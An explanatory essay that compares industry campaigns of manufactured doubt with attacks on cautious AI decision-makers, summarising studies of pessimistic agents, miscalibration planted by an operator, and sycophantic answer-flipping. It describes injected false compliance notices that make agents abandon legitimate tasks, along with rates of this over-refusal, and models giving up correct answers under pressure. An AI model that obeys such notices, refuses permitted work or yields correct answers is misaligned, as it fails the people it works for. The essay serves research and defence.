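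However, the cost of asking a person depends on how busy they are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems whose human experts can review only so many cases. If a long queue raises the cost of a review from 10 to 30, the program should lower its confidence cut-off for answering from 0.9 to 0.7. Keeping it at 0.9 will make the queue longer.

A more elaborate design considers several models of the world and prepares for the worst of them.

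### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combined a worst-case rule with requests for help. Their agent is an idealised program that acts one step at a time and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each step. It has a list of world-models, each of which predicts the results of any action, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

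1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a set level, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It picks the plan for which this figure is highest.
3. It draws one world-model at random according to the probabilities, and one model of how its mentor behaves. The mentor is a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
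4. If the mentor's figure beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst case of zero.

An invented example shows how little doubt can change the result. The agent can repeat a familiar action or try a new one, and an objection to the new action shifts the probabilities slightly:

| World-model | Probability before the objection | Probability after it | Reward from the familiar action | Reward from the new action |
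|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0 |

Before the objection, A and B add up to 0.96, so an agent with a level of 95% leaves C out. The new action then has a worst case of 0.8, so the agent chooses it. After the objection, C is the second most probable model and the agent includes it, which lowers the new action's worst case to zero. The agent goes back to the familiar action, although the expected reward of the new one fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. A campaigner can therefore stall the agent by making C just probable enough for the agent to include it.

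The mentor can end this stalemate. Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would take the new action, and the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples. The agent then hands about 14% of its steps to the mentor. The first reward the mentor earns from the new action rules out C. But suppose the mentor has heard the same objection and prefers the familiar action. The mentor's expected reward is then no higher than the agent's worst case, so the agent never asks and nobody tries the new action.

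Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward will eventually at least match the mentor's, and that the agent will ask for help less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event, even if its designers couldn't have described the event in advance. The proof uses a world-model that predicts zero reward forever after the event but matches the truth until then, so no evidence can rule it out before the event happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include this model, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero.

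The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance of failure is at most (1 − *β*) / *w*, where *β* is the level in step 1 and *w* is the probability the agent initially gave the zero-reward model. If *w* is 0.001 and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, *β* has to be 0.99999. Such a high level is reasonable if a new action might be catastrophic and the familiar ones are harmless.

These guarantees assume that the true environment is on the agent's list, that the mentor's actual behaviour is among the mentor-models, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed amount above zero. They don't assume that anybody is honest. Someone who feeds the agent false reports is part of the true environment, and the agent will eventually do as well as its mentor does in a world that contains this person. But Cohen and Hutter know of no way to bound how long the learning takes in such general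 environments. And if the false reports also mislead the mentor, the agent can match the mentor and still do badly.

Nobody can run the full agent because its calculations are intractable unless its list of models is very simple. Experiments on systems that people can run have found more ordinary weaknesses.

### An operator who wants the system to be unsure

The lead industry controlled most of the research that officials read, whereas a company that runs a cautious automated decision-maker controls the decision-maker itself. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly refusing them. The lender labels these applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a slow and demanding review that many will abandon, so regulators see few refusals.

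To test whether this could work, the researchers trained models to report low confidence for a chosen group while still giving the right answer. In the loan experiment the group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. Someone who checked only the accuracy of the models would have found almost no change:

| Task | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | Average calibration error before and after | Error in the targeted confidence band |
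|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a loan be repaid? | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11 points |
| Is income above $50,000? | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9 points |
| How old is this face? | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 33 points |
| What kind of object is this? | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 points | 58 points |

An auditor can detect the manipulation by comparing the model's confidence with its results. A model is well calibrated if the two match, so that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. The researchers trained the loan model towards 60% confidence for the targeted applicants, but its predictions were correct for 94% of them.

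A lender might refuse to show an auditor its model, or report false confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues therefore add cryptographic proofs, which let the lender demonstrate that the scores come from the real model without revealing how it works. Each case in the loan experiment took 0.42 seconds to prove. They estimate 333 seconds per face for the much larger face model, so checking 1,000 faces would take nearly four days.

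The audit works only if the auditor's test cases include enough of the targeted group, and detection got worse as the researchers removed those cases. A poor result can also have an innocent cause, so it calls for an investigation but doesn't prove cheating. The audit also wouldn't detect an overly strict cut-off, because calibration doesn't depend on where the lender sets it. A lender with a perfectly calibrated model could still demand 99% confidence when the costs justify 90%.

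### False warnings from outside

Someone who doesn't control the system may still be able to add text to what it reads. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested agents, which are language models that use software tools to complete tasks such as reviewing and publishing documents. Xiao took 51 tasks that the agents were supposed to complete and added to each a false notice that a compliance review forbade them to proceed. In the version printed in the paper, the notice includes a statement that it is unverified.

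He then counted how often an agent completed the original task but failed the one with the notice. He ran each test with the original instructions and again with an added instruction to put caution first:

| Model | Stopped by the notice, original instructions | Stopped by the notice, told to put caution first | Original tasks completed, told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 90% |
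| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest to stop under the original instructions and the easiest once Xiao told it to be careful. Testing only on ordinary tasks would have missed this, because it completed 96% of them either way. In one case, a DeepSeek agent reported that the document's official record was marked "approved" and listed no restrictions, but followed the notice anyway.

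Extra caution would be worth some lost work if it made agents better at noticing real dangers, but a smaller experiment gives reason to doubt that they notice the right things. In seven tasks, agents were supposed to leave a document alone because it was under a litigation hold. DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped when a notice in capital letters prohibited any use of the document, but never when the file simply recorded the court case and the hold. GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time with the capitalized notice and 48% with the plain record, while Gemini 3 Flash stopped 43% and 14% of the time, respectively.

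Only the DeepSeek difference was statistically significant, and the pattern didn't consistently reappear in publishing tasks. The plain version also didn't specify what the hold prohibited. Still, these results suggest that agents can react more to words about danger than to facts that imply it.

Attackers can also force deferrals through sensor data, not only text. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor passes a case to human planners when sensor readings look unlike anything in its reference data. Someone able to tamper with the sensors could make it defer on 96% of queries. The agent ordered no wrong repairs, but the planners had to do nearly all its work.

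These are laboratory results. Xiao used synthetic tasks and did not test any deployed product, and the dishonest lender is hypothetical. The results show what an interested party could do, but they do not document a real campaign like those of the cigarette companies.

### Models that drop correct answers

A campaigner can also argue with a system. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked language models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told each model what another model had answered and how accurate it was. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, at six levels of accuracy. They also either showed the model being tested its own first answer or hid it, which made 36 conditions.

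Researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, on 2,000 questions in each condition. When they hid the model's first answer from it, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

With two options, Bayes' rule has a simple consequence: the model should change its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma gave up answers in which it had much more confidence than that:

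| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which a Bayesian would switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than chance, so it should not have affected Gemma's answers. But Gemma usually switched its answer unless its confidence was above 77%.

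Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when it was shown its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. But showing it the first answer also made it overconfident, even when the adviser gave no answer. A designer can therefore make a system less likely to reverse a decision under opposing advice by showing it what it decided before, but this also makes real mistakes harder to correct.

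In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,052 exam questions. Each time a model answered correctly, they presented a coherent argument for a wrong option, rather than bare advice. The most stable model gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and the least stable gave up 97.3%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so a model that works through the argument before replying might do better.

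*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that when users challenged the two models, they replaced about 42% and 43% of their correct answers with wrong ones but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. At the first model's rates, a system that starts out 80% accurate would end up about 49% accurate if someone challenged every answer. Challenges would raise accuracy only if the system started out less than about 25% accurate.

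Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that a single "flip rate" doesn't distinguish between a model correcting a mistake and giving in to pressure. In about 760,000 controlled replays with eleven leading models, they also found that the models most affected by flat contradiction were not generally the ones most affected by a challenge that offered no alternative. Companies that disputed the science on lung cancer used both methods, proposing other causes and saying that nothing had been proved. A developer who tests a system against only one of these methods learns little about how it responds to the other.

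Huang and Zhang also found that pressure shifted answers to yes-or-no questions towards "no". The wording of the question could therefore decide which side benefits, because "no" favours the default when the question is whether to act, but favours acting when the question is whether it is safe to leave things alone.

### Which weaknesses carry over

A designer can easily build a demand for certainty into an automated decision-maker by setting a high cut-off. Xiao's cautious instruction went further, telling the agent to stop at any sign of risk, however weak. Under this instruction, one anonymous notice could block a decision, just as one dissenting expert can when an official follows Bewley's rule. Manufactured doubt can affect worst-case designs in a similar way, although Cohen and Hutter's agent at least leaves out the least probable models.

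Inaction favoured the companies in all the historical cases, but who benefits when an automated decision-maker abstains can depend on its task. An applicant goes without money for the time being if a loan program abstains, while a hazardous product may stay on sale if the program screening it does. Deferral can also benefit whoever receives the case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes an attacker who steers cases to an associate so that the associate earns more by handling them.

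Officials who judged studies one at a time stayed undecided because each study was too weak to persuade them. Language models seem more likely to make the opposite mistake of overreacting to one piece of contrary advice. They can also treat repetition as confirmation. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models generally preferred the more credible source when two sources conflicted, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. A campaign against such a system would therefore gain more from repeating a claim than from criticizing individual studies.

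The lack of a deadline matters whenever a system sends doubtful cases to a queue. Suppose a system defers 50 cases an hour and its reviewers can handle 60. If someone raises the deferrals to 200 an hour, the queue grows by 140 an hour and reaches 1,120 cases after eight hours. Once the interference stops, the reviewers can clear only ten old cases an hour, so they need another 112 hours to catch up. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) concludes that a system's fallback must be able to handle the full load, since attackers can trigger it consistently.

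Automated decision-makers, like officials, can also fail to discount interested sources. The agents in Xiao's experiment had both a reliable record and an anonymous notice, and too often they obeyed the notice. They had an advantage over most officials, who had no trustworthy record to consult and often didn't know who had paid for a study.

### What is different about a program

A program has no donors or voters, so political pressure acts on it indirectly, through the people who choose its cut-off and instructions. They have customers, shareholders or ministers to please. A company that can't sway the system might lobby them for a more "cautious" setting, which would sound responsible and be hard to oppose.

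Objections also cost much less to produce with a language model than with paid experts, and someone who produces many can use only the best. When Nikeghbal and colleagues pooled wrong arguments from several models and picked the most effective one for each question, the models gave up correct answers up to 23.6 percentage points more often than when they faced arguments they had written themselves. Even unreliable objections are a serious threat if the sender can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of stopping the system, 20 attempts will stop it at least once about 88% of the time.

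Every copy of a system has the same weaknesses. Suppose 20 officials each have a 20% chance of independently believing a false warning. The chance that it fools more than half of them is less than one in a thousand. If 20 agencies instead run identical copies of a program on the same input, a warning that fools one copy will usually fool them all. In experiments by Nikeghbal and colleagues, the choice of model being challenged explained 77% of the variation in how often models changed their answers, while the choice of model writing the argument explained only 12%. An agency could reduce the danger by using several different models, if they don't all share the same weakness.

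A delay may last only seconds if a second check can settle the matter automatically. That is an advantage over a regulator who waits years for a study, but the queue in the example above shows how easily a short delay becomes a long one.

The greatest advantage of automated decision-makers is that engineers can test them before anyone relies on them. Xiao ran his agents through the equivalent of 51 versions of the 1965 cigarette bill, with and without the industry's objections, which nobody could have done with the same senator. A fair test needs warnings of real dangers as well as false warnings, because a system that ignores every warning would score perfectly on false ones alone. But an interested party with access to the system can run the same tests and look for whatever makes it stop.

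### Defences and what they cost

The history suggests several protections, and researchers have tried some of them on automated systems. One is to set the threshold before any evidence arrives, based on how harmful each kind of error would be, so that nobody can raise it during the argument. If the estimates of harm are right, fixing the threshold doesn't make decisions worse when the doubt is genuine. But it can't help if the confidence score is wrong. Suppose a program answers only when its confidence is at least 0.90. Its confidence is 0.95, and then it receives opposing advice from a source that is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to 0.93, so it should still answer. If it overreacts by Gemma's average factor of 2.58, its confidence falls to 0.89 and it abstains. The experiments above don't test this kind of threshold against deliberate doubt.

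*Whose Facts Win?* directly tested whether models can count repeated evidence only once. It reports that instructions alone were not enough to stop models from being swayed by repetition, but extra training combined with a reminder about credibility was. Deleting duplicates would also have worked in the paper's artificial setting, but this can also remove independent reports that only look like duplicates. If three independent inspectors each send a warning that is three times as likely when the hazard is real, a system that initially put the hazard's probability at 50% should raise it to 96%. If it treats the three warnings as copies of one, it will raise the probability only to 75%.

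Xiao also tested a way to discount unreliable sources. He labelled each record with how far the agent should trust it, and told the agents not to stop because of an untrusted warning alone. They first had to look for support in official records or in the document itself. On 15 document tasks with false notices, completion changed as follows:

| Model | Original instructions | Told to put caution first | Told to check the source |
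|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

The check helped less in 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 went from 31% under the cautious instruction to only 38%. In the document tasks, forging the trust label on the notice made little difference because agents could still compare the notice with the official record. When Xiao altered the official record, the agents nearly always stopped, as they should have. He supplied the labels himself, but a real system would need a way to establish which sources deserve trust.

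Xiao also tested the check on true warnings, giving the agents documents that really did contain confidential data, with only an untrusted note pointing it out. In seven publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 disclosed the data three times with the check and twice without it, while the other two models disclosed it less often with the check. Seven tasks are too few to establish whether the check makes agents miss true warnings. A larger worry is that official records can be wrong. A system that trusted only official confirmation would have dismissed Clair Patterson's warning about lead in 1965. Xiao's instruction avoids part of this problem by telling agents to examine the underlying content too, but that works only if the harm is visible there.

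Operators can also watch how often a system abstains. *ConfGuard* points out that forcing a monitor to escalate nearly everything is "loud", because the escalation rate across a fleet of machines rises far above normal. Watching the rate wouldn't reveal an attacker who targets a few cases, and a real emergency would raise it too. Operators who assume an attack whenever the rate jumps might switch off the monitor when many machines are failing.

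A deadline with a stated default would prevent an endless wait, as the scheduled cuts in the Montreal Protocol did. For example, if no reviewer confirms a warning within an hour, the agent could go ahead. The studies described here don't test this. When the doubt is genuine, a deadline lets some cases go ahead before anyone has looked at them properly. A deadline also protects a system only if the reviewers can keep up. If the agent acts when time runs out, someone who wants it to act can flood the reviewers with other cases until the hour is up. If it drops the task instead, someone who wants nothing to happen can do the same.

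Small reversible steps would let a system learn something while it waits. An agent that finds a suspicious notice could prepare a draft, or send the document to one colleague first, and hold back the rest. Cohen and Hutter's mentor has a similar role in theory, because the agent learns what a new action does when the mentor tries it. The experiments above don't compare this approach with stopping, and it delays the task somewhat even when the warning is false. It also works only if the step is as reversible as it looks. Sending one colleague a file of medical records and identity numbers may already do the harm the warning was about.
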